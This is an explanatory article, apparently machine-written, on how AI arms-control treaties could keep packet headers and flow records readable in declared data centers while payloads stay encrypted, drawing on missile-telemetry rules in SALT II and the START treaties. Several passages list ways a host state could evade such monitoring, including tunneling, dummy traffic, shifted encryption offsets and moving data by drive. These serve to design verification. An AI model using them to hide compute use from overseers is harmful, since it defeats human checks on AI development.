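# Treaty clauses that keep traffic metadata readable in declared AI data centers while content stays encrypted

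## What would inspectors want to know, and why is the traffic encrypted?

A metadata transparency clause is a proposed provision for international agreements on artificial intelligence. Under such an agreement, a state (the host) would list its large AI data centers and open them to monitoring by a foreign state or an international body (the inspector). The machines in these centers exchange enormous amounts of data, all of which the host has good reasons to encrypt. The clause would let the host keep the content (prompts, answers, model parameters and training data) secret while giving the inspector an agreed description of the traffic, including which machines exchanged data, how much each sent to the other, and when. The host could supply this description by leaving parts of each message readable, reporting fixed measurements, or handing over signed summaries.

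No state has accepted such a clause, and no published draft agreement appears to contain one. The fullest draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, or arithmetic steps) and put runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ under supervision. Its Article VII commits the parties to continuous verification of how they use their declared chips, and the permitted methods include measurements of "power, thermal, and networking characteristics". That wording is broad enough to cover traffic metadata, but the article leaves the choice of methods to the treaty's technical body and mentions neither packet headers nor encryption. *Article X* of a draft treaty on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* comes closer to limiting encryption. Parties would agree not to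 use deliberate concealment that impedes verification by "national technical means", the arms-control term for a state's own satellites and other remote collection. It is unclear whether encrypting a network inside a building would count as such concealment.

Governments have not gone as far as the drafters. In September 2026 the United States and China proposed a system for flagging AI incidents that threaten national security (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). Such a system does not require data center inspections. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote in November that mutually acceptable verification arrangements still need research, testing and contact with public authorities and industry.

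Cloud companies already record chip-hours, network layout and bandwidth use for billing and fraud detection, and a treaty clause could use these records. The survey *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates monitoring based on them as deployable now, but places international proposals for governing computing power at the conceptual or early negotiation stage.

### Two questions about a declared site

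*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which organizations that own or use large AI clusters declare what they have and what they run on it, preferably through technology that keeps the details confidential. Verification then means checking that the declarations are accurate and complete. For a single declared data center, an inspector needs to establish whether the declared workloads ran as described and whether the machines ran anything else.

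A host might misstate a workload, for example by declaring that a cluster spent March serving a chatbot with one model when it served another. Or the host might describe the work truthfully even though it breaks a rule, for example because the model lacked a required approval. Baker and colleagues therefore separate the check that a declaration is accurate from the check that the declared model, data and code have the required properties. Traffic metadata can contribute to the first check but can do very little for the second, since addresses and byte counts don't show whether a model passed a safety test.

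To detect undeclared work, Baker and colleagues rely on what they call compute accounting, in which the inspector tries to match all large-scale use of the chips to declared and compliant activities and asks about any use left over. Metadata looks better suited to this task because a large undeclared job usually has to spread over many machines, which then have to exchange data.

The scheme also covers data centers that the host never declared, which monitoring at declared sites cannot find. A host that wants to cheat will do so wherever it is least likely to be caught, so the chance of detecting a violation is roughly that of the weakest check in the whole regime. A metadata clause that yields very good traffic records from declared sites would therefore add little if the host could build another site undetected.

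The size of the job an inspector must be able to detect depends on the rule. Baker and colleagues aim to detect work that occupies thousands of AI chips for several months. The 2025 draft agreement is far stricter. By its figures, 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips would need about two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit. At that rate, 10,000 of them would reach it in a little over a day. An inspector enforcing that limit at a large site would need records that show a single day of unexplained work, so monthly totals would not be enough.

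### The path of a packet

When a cluster trains a language model, an accelerator, the specialized chip that does the arithmetic, finishes a step and holds a block of gradients, the numbers the training program uses to adjust the model. The block then has to reach another machine. The server's network interface card (NIC) fetches it directly from memory, without involving the server's main processor. This technique, called remote direct memory access (RDMA), carries most of the heavy traffic in AI clusters. *MACsec-Protected RDMA on DPUs* (Inavolu and Hasan, 2026) lists training, inference and storage among RDMA's uses.

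The NIC cuts the block into packets and puts a series of headers in front of each one. On Ethernet networks the common format is RoCE, which wraps RDMA in ordinary internet packets. From front to back, a packet that writes data into another machine's memory looks like this:

| Part of the packet | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Ethernet header | Hardware addresses for the next hop |
| IP header | Network addresses of source and destination |
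| UDP header | Port number 4791, which marks the packet as RoCE |
| Base transport header | Type of operation, connection number, sequence number |
| Extended RDMA header | Memory address, access key, length of the transfer |
| Payload | The content, here a slice of the gradients |
| Two checksums | Values for detecting damage in transit |

Someone who could read only the headers would still learn which two machines communicated, over which connection, what kind of operation they performed and how much data it moved.

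The NIC sends the packet to a switch, which needs only the headers to forward it. Cisco explains in its guide to AI networks that only the end devices handle the machine-learning side of the exchange, and the network forwards the packets like any others. The packet passes through one or more further switches to another NIC, which writes the payload into memory. Engineers group packets that share a source, a destination and a connection into a flow, so one log line can represent millions of packets.

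This packet never leaves the building. Network engineers call traffic between machines inside a data center "east-west" traffic. An answer to a chatbot user instead travels from the server's NIC through a front-end network to the edge of the facility, then out over a small number of fiber links. Traffic that crosses the edge is called "north-south" and includes incoming prompts, outgoing answers, and administrators' logins.

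A large training run can move far more data between units of accelerators than a chatbot sends out. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note on devices that copy traffic off a link, last updated in April 2026, Cankaya estimates that a unit of 256 accelerators serving a chatbot at full load would send out about 385,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second. Each token needs about 250 bytes, nearly all of it packaging, so the total is 0.77 gigabits per second. If the same unit joins a larger training run, its links to other units can carry 204,800 gigabits per second, some 266,000 times as much. This compares estimated traffic with maximum capacity, so the real gap will usually be smaller, though still very large.

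Training produces so much internal traffic because the job has to be split among many machines, which can be done in several ways. In data parallelism, each group of machines keeps a copy of the model and works through different data, and the groups exchange gradients after every step to keep the copies identical. In pipeline parallelism, each group holds a few successive layers of one model and passes its intermediate results, called activations, to the group with the next layers. In tensor parallelism, several accelerators share the arithmetic within a single layer and trade partial results so often that operators prefer to connect them with the fastest links available, typically inside one rack.

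These exchanges are also synchronized. Cisco notes that all the accelerators in a cluster start their transfers at the same moment, at full line rate. Serving a finished model takes much less bandwidth, and Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose using this difference. Their example is a group of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything else, which can carry text but is too slow for gradients. But heavy traffic between servers inside the cluster doesn't prove that a model is being trained. Many services now process the prompt on one server and generate the answer on another, and the first has to send the second its KV cache, the model's working memory of the conversation.

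### Whom the encryption keeps out

The payloads on these networks contain most of what an AI developer wants to protect. Baker and colleagues list model weights (the learned parameters), algorithms, and training and user data. They note that in past arms control, it was politically crucial that verification methods not leak security-relevant secrets. The weights are especially exposed because servers load them from storage over the network, where an eavesdropper on the right link could copy them.

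The obvious reason to encrypt the traffic is to protect it from spies and disloyal staff. According to Inavolu and Hasan, a hidden tap, a compromised switch or another customer on the same network could read a KV cache in transit. They add that programs such as web browsers encrypt their traffic in software, but this doesn't work for RDMA. RDMA traffic bypasses the operating system and never passes through that software, so the network hardware has to encrypt it.

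Cloud companies rent parts of one cluster to different tenants, so tenants are a threat to one another. Oracle's advice for its own accelerator clusters is to assume that tenants "can and will" probe the network hardware they share. Tenants may also distrust the cloud company. StorageReview links NVIDIA's newest encryption features to the worries of AI labs that run proprietary models on shared infrastructure.

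The inspector joins this list as soon as an agreement takes effect. Foreign staff, and perhaps foreign equipment, would be close to the links, and the host has to assume that the inspector's government also runs an intelligence service. Under some proposals, the host would still accept a good deal of exposure. For supervised training runs, Article IV of the 2025 draft would give the treaty body all the training code and supervised access to all the training data. A host that would refuse those terms might still accept inspectors reading metadata. A metadata clause would probably fit best at sensitive facilities, where the same draft allows more automated methods and less physical access.

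With ordinary network encryption, the operator holds the keys, and Cankaya points out that the operator can store them and later decrypt recorded traffic to answer a challenge. A trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip, is designed to hide the keys from the operator. If the chip discards them after each session, nobody can recover the content, and a host under suspicion could not decrypt the traffic to clear itself. The readable metadata might then be most of the available evidence.

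### How widespread encryption is in late 2026

Most AI clusters probably still send their internal traffic unencrypted. Cankaya wrote in April that most frontier AI computing ran on unencrypted internal networks, and named Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia, AMD's Instinct, Cerebras and Groq as systems that do not encrypt the links between accelerators. NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Multilayered Security Protects Data Centers and AI Workloads* states that the keys in InfiniBand, the main alternative to Ethernet in large clusters, control which devices may communicate and "don't encrypt data". Cankaya adds that north-south traffic is also often readable at the facility edge, because providers tend to remove the internet encryption earlier, at outlying network sites.

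The reason is mainly speed. On NVIDIA's Hopper chips, encrypted data had to detour through buffers in main memory. The next generation, Blackwell, could avoid this only when the processor next to it supported the same standard. Cankaya expected low-overhead encrypted RDMA no earlier than the Rubin generation.

Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*, from June 2026, describes a Rubin rack that encrypts data across its high-speed interconnects. The article lists eleven cloud providers, including Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave, that are adopting Confidential Computing, NVIDIA's version of trusted execution. According to VentureBeat, the rack encrypts every connection among its 72 graphics processors and 36 central processors. For traffic between racks, NVIDIA offers separate software that encrypts at up to 800 gigabits per second. Ethernet is also gaining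 encryption. The Ultra Ethernet specification of June 2025 defines an encryption layer for AI networks, though Semiconductor Engineering's *Network Security For AI/HPC* predicts that the new protocol will coexist with RoCE for some time.

All of this describes what the equipment can do. We can't tell from a list of adopters what share of their machines run with encryption switched on, and there seems to be no industry-wide count. When Inavolu and Hasan demonstrated a way to encrypt RoCE in 2026, they still presented unencrypted RoCE as the normal case. The encrypted share is therefore very likely rising from a low base, but it is hard to be more precise.

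A host's present habits may be a poor guide to its behavior under a treaty. An operator that doesn't encrypt its network traffic today would have good reason to start before foreign inspectors arrived. How much the inspectors could still read would depend on how many of each packet's headers the operator encrypted along with the payload.

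## Have rival states agreed before to keep their own signals readable?

The closest precedent comes from nuclear arms control. When engineers test-fly a long-range missile, sensors on board record data such as its acceleration and the timing of its stages. The missile radios this data, called telemetry, to the ground as it flies, because the engineers can't count on getting the missile back. Anyone with a good enough antenna in the right place can record the broadcast, and during the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union each listened to the other's tests. Either side could encrypt its telemetry, and between 1979 and 2010 Washington and Moscow negotiated three different rules on how much a tester could hide.

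### SALT II: encryption unless it impedes verification

SALT II, which Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed in June 1979, limited some things that a satellite cannot photograph. It limited the throw-weight of submarine-launched missiles, meaning the combined weight of the reentry vehicles (the cones that carry warheads back through the atmosphere), the mechanism that releases them, and any decoys. It also limited how many times a missile could simulate releasing a reentry vehicle during a test, since a missile that simulates twelve releases can probably carry twelve warheads. Telemetry helps a rival estimate both the throw-weight and the number of simulated releases.

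Article XV of the SALT II treaty, in the text reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, prohibits "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification by national technical means". The draft AI treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website uses nearly the same wording. The SALT II negotiators evidently thought encryption needed separate treatment, because they added an understanding that each side could encrypt its telemetry but could not engage in "deliberate denial of telemetric information" when the denial impeded verification.

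Whether encryption broke this rule depended on what the hidden data contained, which only the tester knew. To accuse the tester convincingly, the other side would have had to name the measurements it was missing, which would have revealed something about what its antennas could pick up. The treaty sent compliance questions to a joint commission, where each side could supply further information "on a voluntary basis".

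SALT II never entered into force, although both governments said they would respect its limits. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Ronald Reagan abandoned it in 1986 and cited the encryption of missile telemetry among the Soviet violations. A clause that let a host encrypt packet headers unless this impeded verification would risk the same dispute.

### START I: a general ban with narrow exceptions

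START I, which George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in July 1991, required each side to broadcast all telemetry from its missile tests. Article X, as printed in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *START I Treaty*, also banned "any activity that denies full access to telemetric information". It lists encryption, jamming, beaming the signal too narrowly for outsiders to catch, and encapsulation, which means storing the data in a capsule or reentry vehicle instead of broadcasting it. The word "including" comes before the list, so other ways of denying access would also have been violations.

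The state running the test still chose what to measure. It could keep data from its rival by leaving out a sensor, but then its own engineers would not have the data either.

The ban had exceptions for encapsulation and encryption. The details are in the U.S. State Department's *Protocol on Telemetric Information* (2002), the amended text of the treaty's Telemetry Protocol:

| | Encapsulation | Encryption |
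|---|---|---|
| Which data | Reentry-vehicle measurements made while hot, charged gas around the vehicle blocks radio signals | Data about the front section, which carries the reentry vehicles, after it has separated from the rest of the missile |
| Which missiles | Any type; for the old U.S. Minuteman II, the exception covered the whole flight | Former and retired types, plus up to two tests a year of one existing type per side |

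Together the exceptions could apply to no more than eleven flight tests per side each year. If a missile type had ever flown with a dispensing mechanism, which releases several reentry vehicles one after another, no more than four of the eleven tests could involve that type. A flight that used both encapsulation and encryption counted as two. A side that wanted to encrypt tests of an existing type had to name the type in advance and could not switch to another until it retired the first. The Minuteman II was given an exception because it already stored its data this way and a redesign would have been difficult and expensive, according to the U.S. government's commentary, available from the Federation of American Scientists as *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information*.

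Even on a flight covered by an exception, the tester could not encrypt data about how the stages or the dispensing mechanism worked. It also could not broadcast those data from a reentry vehicle, where an exception might have let it encrypt them. The result was fairly similar to a packet with an encrypted payload and a cleartext header, because the tester could sometimes hide what the missile carried, but the other side could still follow how the missile flew and released its load.

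### Making the recordings usable

Besides keeping its broadcasts readable, the tester had to hand over tapes of everything it had broadcast during each test, at first within 50 days and later within 65. It had to mark any gaps in the recording and explain them where possible. If the other side found the tapes incomplete or too poor to process, it had 45 days to complain. The tester then had 30 days, later extended to 45, to send an explanation or, if possible, new copies. A side that was still unsatisfied could take the matter to the treaty's joint commission.

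A telemetry tape is a long string of bits that means little without a description of its format, so START I also required "interpretive data". The tester had to disclose how many bits made up a word, how many words made up a frame, where each data element sat in the frame, and how the equipment had encoded and compressed it. But the tester had to name the measured quantities and give the formulas for converting them into physical values only where the other side needed them to determine the acceleration of the stages and dispensing mechanism, when these separated, and when the missile released its reentry vehicles. For everything else, according to the U.S. commentary, a label was enough, and it did not have to describe what the sensor measured.

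The tester also had to calculate an acceleration profile of the missile, with at least five values a second and, where possible, a precision better than 0.1 meters per second squared. This helped the other side estimate throw-weight and count real and simulated warhead releases. A tester without any relevant measurements still had to provide a profile based on engineering estimates, so it could not avoid the requirement by removing sensors.

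The two countries used different recorders, so each had to demonstrate its equipment and let the other acquire it. An annex in the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the *Protocol on Telemetric Information* lists the machines by model number. The Russian list includes magnetic tape recorders, and the American list includes a Panasonic video recorder. Either country could send up to 14 people to the other for training, and the supplier could send up to 14 people for maintenance. A country that introduced a new tape or player had to demonstrate it at least 30 days before the first flight that used it. If only the recording format changed, the country could send a written description 60 days ahead instead.

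Another annex, which the State Department published as *Releasability of Telemetric Information*, barred the receiving side from making the data public without agreement. Officials who needed the data for treaty work could still see them.

### New START: a few launches a year

START I expired in December 2009. In the talks on its successor, Russia wanted to end the duty to share telemetry. According to a Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation commentary from the time, Russia argued that it was building new missiles while the United States was not. Equal rules would therefore have exposed more on the Russian side.

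New START, signed in April 2010, kept an exchange of telemetry but made it much smaller. According to the U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the two sides met early each year in the Bilateral Consultative Commission and agreed on a number of launches, the same for both and never more than five. Each side then chose which of its own launches to share telemetry from.

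The telemetry annex published by the U.S. Department of Defense prohibited encryption and other ways of denying access to telemetry only on launches that a side meant to consider for exchange. On any other launch, the tester could use "any method of denying access". The exchange excluded data from reentry vehicles, which the tester could encrypt even on a launch whose other telemetry it shared.

In February 2012, the Bilateral Consultative Commission narrowed the exchange further by fixing which part of the flight would be shared. It did so on the day it adopted *Agreement Number 1* (2012), on equipment demonstrations. For a missile with a dispensing mechanism, sharing began when the first stage ignited and ended with the command to separate the mechanism from the final stage. The reentry vehicles are released after that point, so the exchange left out the release, which START I was carefully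 written to keep visible.

Both sides could accept this because New START limited the numbers of deployed missiles, bombers, warheads and launchers. Inspectors could check the warhead count by looking at the front of a missile, so telemetry was no longer essential for verifying the limits. The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, complained that the parties had agreed on only one exchange a year and that Moscow would probably choose tests of aging missiles. The rules did allow Russia to choose such tests.

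### How the exchange ended

Russia notified the United States on February 28, 2023, that it was suspending New START. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control*, Vladimir Putin cited British and French nuclear weapons and Western efforts to defeat Russia in the war in Ukraine. Neither reason concerned telemetry. In June the United States announced that it would stop supplying telemetry on its own launches (Reuters, *US to stop giving Russia some New START nuclear arms data*, 2023).

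The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty*, which covers 2024, found that Russia had violated its duty to discuss and agree on the exchange. Moscow had refused to convene the commission, so the two sides never agreed on a number of launches. As a result, "no exchange of telemetric information occurred", even though the department considered the suspension legally invalid.

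According to the same report, even without the treaty's verification measures, the United States assessed with high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2024. It could not rule out that Russia had exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. The report attributes this uncertainty to the loss of inspections, data updates and notifications, and does not list telemetry among the missing measures. This fits the view that the New START telemetry exchange mattered more as a gesture of openness than as a check on the numbers.

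The treaty expired on February 5, 2026. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) noted that no binding limits remained on the two arsenals and no negotiations were under way. Donald Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead of an extension. In November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in Shenzhen that nuclear risks had to come down, according to Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Days later, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, saw no grounds yet for early disarmament talks among the three countries, according to *Рябков* (2026), published by the state outlet RT. The United States and Russia therefore have no telemetry exchange in operation today, and none seems close.

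### How far the comparison holds

Missile telemetry and packet headers both exist for their owners' purposes. A missile tester broadcasts telemetry because its engineers need the measurements, and a cluster operator leaves at least some header fields readable because switches can't deliver packets without them. A treaty can build on such a signal without requiring anyone to create a new one.

The big difference is that a missile's broadcast reaches ships, aircraft and ground stations that the tester does not control. The other side therefore had its own recording, however patchy, to compare with the official tapes. New START strengthened this check by requiring the tester to announce, to the nearest tenth of a megahertz, the frequencies it would use on any launch it might share. For encapsulated data, START I similarly required the tester, where possible, to broadcast measurements from before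 and after the radio blackout, partly so that the other side could judge whether the tapes were authentic.

Traffic between racks doesn't leave the building, so an inspector who receives a file of packet headers from the host can't check it against anything unless the inspector has equipment on the links or the records are signed by trusted devices, as sensor data are in nuclear test-ban monitoring. A rule against encrypting headers would therefore achieve little by itself. The START negotiators could concentrate on keeping missile telemetry readable because each side could already intercept some of it from outside the other's territory.

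AI data centers would also produce far more data than missile tests. A long-range missile's stages burn for about five minutes at most, so even five launches a year would have given each side less than half an hour of New START data, while a large cluster runs day and night. START I's deadlines would also be too slow. Under the original deadlines, a side could wait about four months to get a tape, complain about a gap and receive the reply. A large site could reach the 2025 draft AI agreement's training limit in about a day, so an inspector would need records within hours or days, and answers about gaps almost as fast.

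Missile telemetry mostly concerned weapons owned by the state that signed the treaty, but cluster traffic concerns private companies and their customers, whose competitors may be based in the inspecting state. START I's release annex barred publication but did not expressly forbid a government from passing data to one of its own companies, which a metadata clause would need to do.

New START's parity model transfers especially badly to data centers. If two states each opened the same number of data centers and each chose which ones, either could run a forbidden job at a site it had not chosen. Letting each state pick its own sample can build confidence between states that expect each other to comply, but it can't catch a state that intends to cheat. START I is the better model for verification because it covered every flight test and allowed only a limited number of exceptions. It is also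 more demanding, and by 2010 Russia was no longer willing to accept it.

### What a metadata clause could borrow

START I's open-ended definition of denial is probably the most valuable part to copy. Each of the four methods it names has a rough equivalent in a data center. A host could encrypt a header field that it had promised to leave readable. It could hide the real traffic among dummy packets, which would work like jamming, or send sensitive traffic over an unmonitored link, which would work like a narrow beam. It could also copy the data onto drives and carry them to another room, which is encapsulation in nearly the original sense. A clause that prohibited only encryption would still allow the other three.

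A metadata clause would also need a counterpart to the rule against broadcasting stage data from a reentry vehicle. Network equipment can wrap one packet inside another, so that the outer header shows only a relay's address while the real source and destination are encrypted. Without a rule against moving information that must be disclosed into the encrypted part of the packet, a host could comply with the clause's wording and reveal almost nothing.

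Interpretive data would matter at least as much for clusters as for missiles. A network address identifies a machine only to someone who has the operator's inventory, and a byte count is ambiguous unless the reader knows whether it includes headers and retransmissions. START I's split between format and meaning looks useful here, because the host could explain the layout of the whole record but reveal a field's meaning only where the inspector needs it to check a limit. A clause could also adopt two safeguards that New START added. The testing side had to supply complete interpretive data for every launch whose recordings it shared, without referring back to earlier sets. It also had to send a test recording whenever it changed its format, so that the other side could try out the new description.

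Exclusions work better when the text defines them by content and caps them. START I did both, and its lock-in rule kept a side from moving the encryption exception each year to the missile of greatest interest. A host might likewise get a fixed number of hours each year in which it could withhold traffic records for a named cluster, but could not shift those hours to another cluster at will. Even a small allowance could be dangerous, because a day without traffic records could be long enough to hide an entire banned run at a large site, whereas START I's encryption exceptions never covered the measurements that mattered most for the treaty's limits. An exclusion for AI traffic would have to keep some basic measure, such as total bytes, available throughout.

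The complaint procedure could carry over with shorter deadlines. It would help to keep START I's requirement that the supplier report its own gaps, because an unexplained gap then counts against the host from the start. START I set no consequence for repeated poor explanations. If the second was as poor as the first, the matter went to a commission in which the accused side had to agree to any solution. A clause could instead specify what the host must do when records are missing, such as allow a physical inspection or pause the work.

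New START's collapse also suggests making disclosure the default. Its telemetry exchange required a new joint decision every year, so Russia could stop it by not attending the meeting. START I required disclosure for each flight test, without further consent. No treaty wording can stop a determined state from leaving, but if a host had to switch off a running data feed to end disclosure, the other parties would know immediately rather than months later, when it missed a meeting.

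START I let its joint commission change technical details without a new round of ratification, and the commission used this power to extend the deadlines for tapes and for replies to complaints. Network formats change much faster than missile recorders did, so negotiators would do well to put the list of readable fields in an annex that a technical body can revise.

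## What could a clause require, and can an encrypted packet carry it?

Besides listing the readable fields, negotiators need to settle where on a packet's path to record traffic, because the information available differs from point to point. A NIC has access to the data it sends before encrypting it. A switch in the middle of the network can read only what the NIC left readable. A monitoring device on a fiber receives the same bits as the switch but doesn't depend on the host's software. A clause could use any of these points, and each suits a different kind of disclosure.

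### Three designs

Under a cleartext-header clause, the host encrypts payloads but leaves agreed header fields readable, and the inspector reads them from the network links. The network taps that Cankaya proposes work roughly this way. Each tap adds a timestamp, keeps the headers and replaces each payload with a hash, a short fingerprint that would change if the payload did. The inspector gets a very detailed record but needs equipment on site. Storage is also a problem, since Cankaya estimates that keeping headers and hashes takes about three times as much space as keeping payload hashes alone.

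A telemetry clause requires fixed measurements, such as bytes sent per port, on a schedule. NICs and switches already keep these counts and can do so however the host encrypts its traffic. However, a port counter shows only how much traffic a machine handled, not which other machines it communicated with.

Signed flow summaries fill that gap. A device groups packets into flows, writes one record for each flow, and signs the records in batches so that later changes can be detected. The signature doesn't prove that the device counted correctly. IPFIX, an existing internet standard for such records, has the device first send a template listing the fields and their lengths. The template is close to the "interpretive data" of START I. Ordinary flow monitoring often samples only about one packet in a thousand and scales up the result. That is good enough for managing a network, but a treaty clause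 would have to specify whether such sampling is allowed.

| | Cleartext headers | Telemetry fields | Signed flow summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields | Addresses, packet length, type of operation, sequence number | Bytes and packets per port | Source, destination, start, duration, bytes, packets |
| Measuring point | Links between racks or at the building's edge | NICs and switch ports | NICs, or switches that can see the true addresses |
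| Reader | The inspector's equipment on the links | The inspector's server, from scheduled reports | The inspector's server, from signed batches |
| Must headers stay readable? | Yes | No | Only if a switch makes the records |

The designs work better together. If a NIC's port counter shows 50 gigabytes sent in a minute and its flow records add up to 40, the host has to explain the 10-gigabyte difference. Header samples can show whether the flow records describe packets that crossed the link.

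### An illustrative schedule of fields

The schedule below illustrates the detail a clause would need. Its intervals and retention periods are invented, and no treaty draft or network standard seems to contain a similar schedule.

| Field | Definition | Reported | Kept for | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port counters | Bytes and packets each NIC sent and received, including headers and retransmissions | Every 15 seconds | 1 year | Nothing |
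| Flow records | Source NIC, destination NIC, start, duration, bytes and packets for one connection over at most one second | In hourly batches | 90 days | Addresses outside the site, which become "outside" |
| Header samples | Addresses, packet length, type of operation, connection and sequence numbers | From links the inspector picks at random | 30 days | Memory addresses, access keys, payloads |
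| Job number | The declared job a connection belongs to | With each flow record | 90 days | Names of customers and models |
| Encryption settings | For each NIC: protocol, byte at which encryption starts, use of tunnels | Daily and at every change | Life of the agreement | Keys |
| Exceptions | Missing intervals, packets that failed authentication, packets sent unencrypted | Within an hour | 1 year | Nothing |

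The definitions need the most care. "Bytes sent", for example, could include or exclude the headers and checksums, which take up about 62 bytes in a RoCE packet on an ordinary Ethernet network. Including them adds 1.5 percent to the count for a packet with a 4,096-byte payload, but nearly doubles it for one with a 64-byte payload. Two untampered devices that follow different counting rules would therefore report different totals for the same traffic, and the inspector could not tell the discrepancy from cheating.

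"Connection" is just as hard to define. Network engineers usually define a flow by its addresses and port numbers. But Ultra Ethernet NICs can spread one connection's packets over many routes by varying a number that switches use to choose a path. If that number is in the port field, a device using the usual definition would split one connection into dozens or hundreds of flows. The clause would have to require the device to ignore that number.

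A site with 100,000 H100 chips could reach the 2025 draft agreement's training limit in under three hours, long before a daily report arrived. This is a reason to require hourly delivery, even though it looks demanding.

### How much data a large site would produce

Suppose a cluster has 100,000 NICs. Each NIC reports four 8-byte counters every 15 seconds and produces 100 flow records a second, each 64 bytes long. These figures are assumed, not measured on a real cluster.

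The counters for the whole site take up 3.2 megabytes per report. At 5,760 reports a day, that is about 18 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Each counter needs 8 bytes because a 4-byte counter would overflow after 4.3 gigabytes, which a port running at 800 gigabits per second sends in 43 milliseconds. Adding 16 bytes of device number and time and a 64-byte signature to each report would raise the daily volume to about 65 gigabytes, which is still small.

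The flow records come to 640 megabytes per second, or about 55 terabytes a day. A 64-byte record has room for two 16-byte addresses, an 8-byte start time, an 8-byte byte count, and four 4-byte fields for the duration, packet count, connection and job number. Sending the records would use very little network capacity, since each NIC would produce only 6,400 bytes of them a second. Storing them is harder, because 90 days of records would fill about 5 petabytes.

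Most of that volume comes from the one-second limit on each record. If the 100 records a second describe 100 long-lived connections, one record per connection per minute would cut the total to 0.9 terabytes a day. The inspector could no longer see the timing of individual training steps, which may last only seconds, but would still know who sent how much to whom.

Headers would need far more storage than flow records. A NIC that runs at 400 gigabits per second and fills its packets with 4,096-byte payloads sends about 12 million packets a second. If the inspector kept 64 bytes from each one, the site would produce 6.7 exabytes a day at full load, which is more than 100,000 times the volume of the flow records and more than any inspector could store. Sampling would reduce the volume. Cankaya's cost estimate assumes that taps would examine about 0.01 percent of the traffic between units of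 accelerators, and at that rate the headers would still take up to 670 terabytes a day.

Data volume is therefore a reason for a clause to require counters and flow records for all traffic, and headers only for occasional checks. Reporting counters every second would raise the total to only 276 gigabytes a day, so a host that objected to more frequent counters would have to cite secrecy rather than volume.

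### How a header can stay readable and still resist tampering

Modern network encryption can leave a header readable and still protect it from alteration along the route, using a technique called authenticated encryption with associated data. MACsec, IPsec, PSP and Ultra Ethernet can all use the same version of it, AES-GCM, which works as follows.

1. The sending NIC divides the packet at an agreed byte. The part in front of that byte is the associated data, A, which stays readable. The part behind it is the plaintext, P.
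2. The NIC takes a secret key, K, which it shares with the receiver, and a nonce, N, a number that must never repeat under the same key. It usually builds the nonce from a packet counter.
3. From K and N it generates a stream of random-looking bits and combines them with P to produce the ciphertext, C. It leaves A as it was.
4. It computes a 16-byte tag, T, from A, C and their lengths, and sends A, C and T.
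5. The receiver computes the tag again from the A and C that arrived. If the result differs from T, it drops the packet. Otherwise it decrypts C.

The protection comes from the way the tag mixes the header with the ciphertext. The NIC cuts A, C and a final block with their lengths into 16-byte blocks X₁ to Xₘ, derives a secret value S from the key, and computes

T = X₁·Sᵐ ⊕ X₂·Sᵐ⁻¹ ⊕ … ⊕ Xₘ·S ⊕ M

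where ⊕ combines two blocks bit by bit, · is a special multiplication that again gives a 16-byte block, and M is a mask computed from K and N. If someone changes the destination address, one of the X blocks changes, and the correct tag changes by an amount that depends on S. An attacker who doesn't know S has to guess. For a 4,096-byte packet, which has about 260 blocks, a guess succeeds with a probability of at most about 1 in 2¹²⁰.

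This protects the header against outsiders, but it does not let an inspector verify the header. Only a holder of the key can check the tag, and the inspector must not have the key, because the same key decrypts the payload. The inspector therefore cannot tell a valid tag from a false one. Even a valid tag would not show that the header is accurate, because the sender holds the key and can compute a valid tag for any header it writes.

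The inspector could still make some use of the check. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium (2025) requires NICs to count the packets that fail it and those that bypass encryption. The schedule above has an "exceptions" line because of these counts. A sudden rise in failures would suggest that something between the two NICs was altering packets, or that someone had misconfigured a key.

The authentication tag cannot cover header fields that routers and switches rewrite in transit. Every router lowers a counter that stops lost packets from circulating forever, and a congested switch may set a mark that signals the machines to slow down. The addresses come at the end of an internet header, after these fields, so the protection can start at the addresses. Ultra Ethernet also lets a congested switch cut off a packet's payload and forward only the front. This removes the tag along with the payload, so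 the receiver cannot authenticate what is left. A clause should exclude these trimmed packets from any rule that relies on authenticated headers.

### Where encryption starts, and whose addresses show

A clause that says only "headers shall remain readable" would leave two loopholes. The host could start encrypting so early in each packet that little useful information stayed readable, or it could wrap each packet in another with different addresses. The clause has to close both loopholes for every protocol at the site. There may well be several, because Semiconductor Engineering expects IPsec to keep protecting RoCE traffic, MACsec to protect the links between data centers, and Ultra Ethernet traffic to use its own security layer.

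| Protocol | What it protects | Where encryption starts | Are the true endpoints visible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACsec | One link at a time | 0, 30 or 50 bytes into the protected data | Only with an offset of 30 or 50 |
| IPsec today | The path between two machines or two gateways | Directly behind the security header | Yes in transport mode, no in tunnel mode |
| PSP, and the draft successor to IPsec's packet format | The same | Adjustable in steps of 4 bytes | Yes in transport mode; in tunnel mode only if the offset exposes the inner header |
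| Ultra Ethernet | The path between two NICs | Adjustable for each group of NICs that shares a key | Yes, unless another tunnel wraps the packet |

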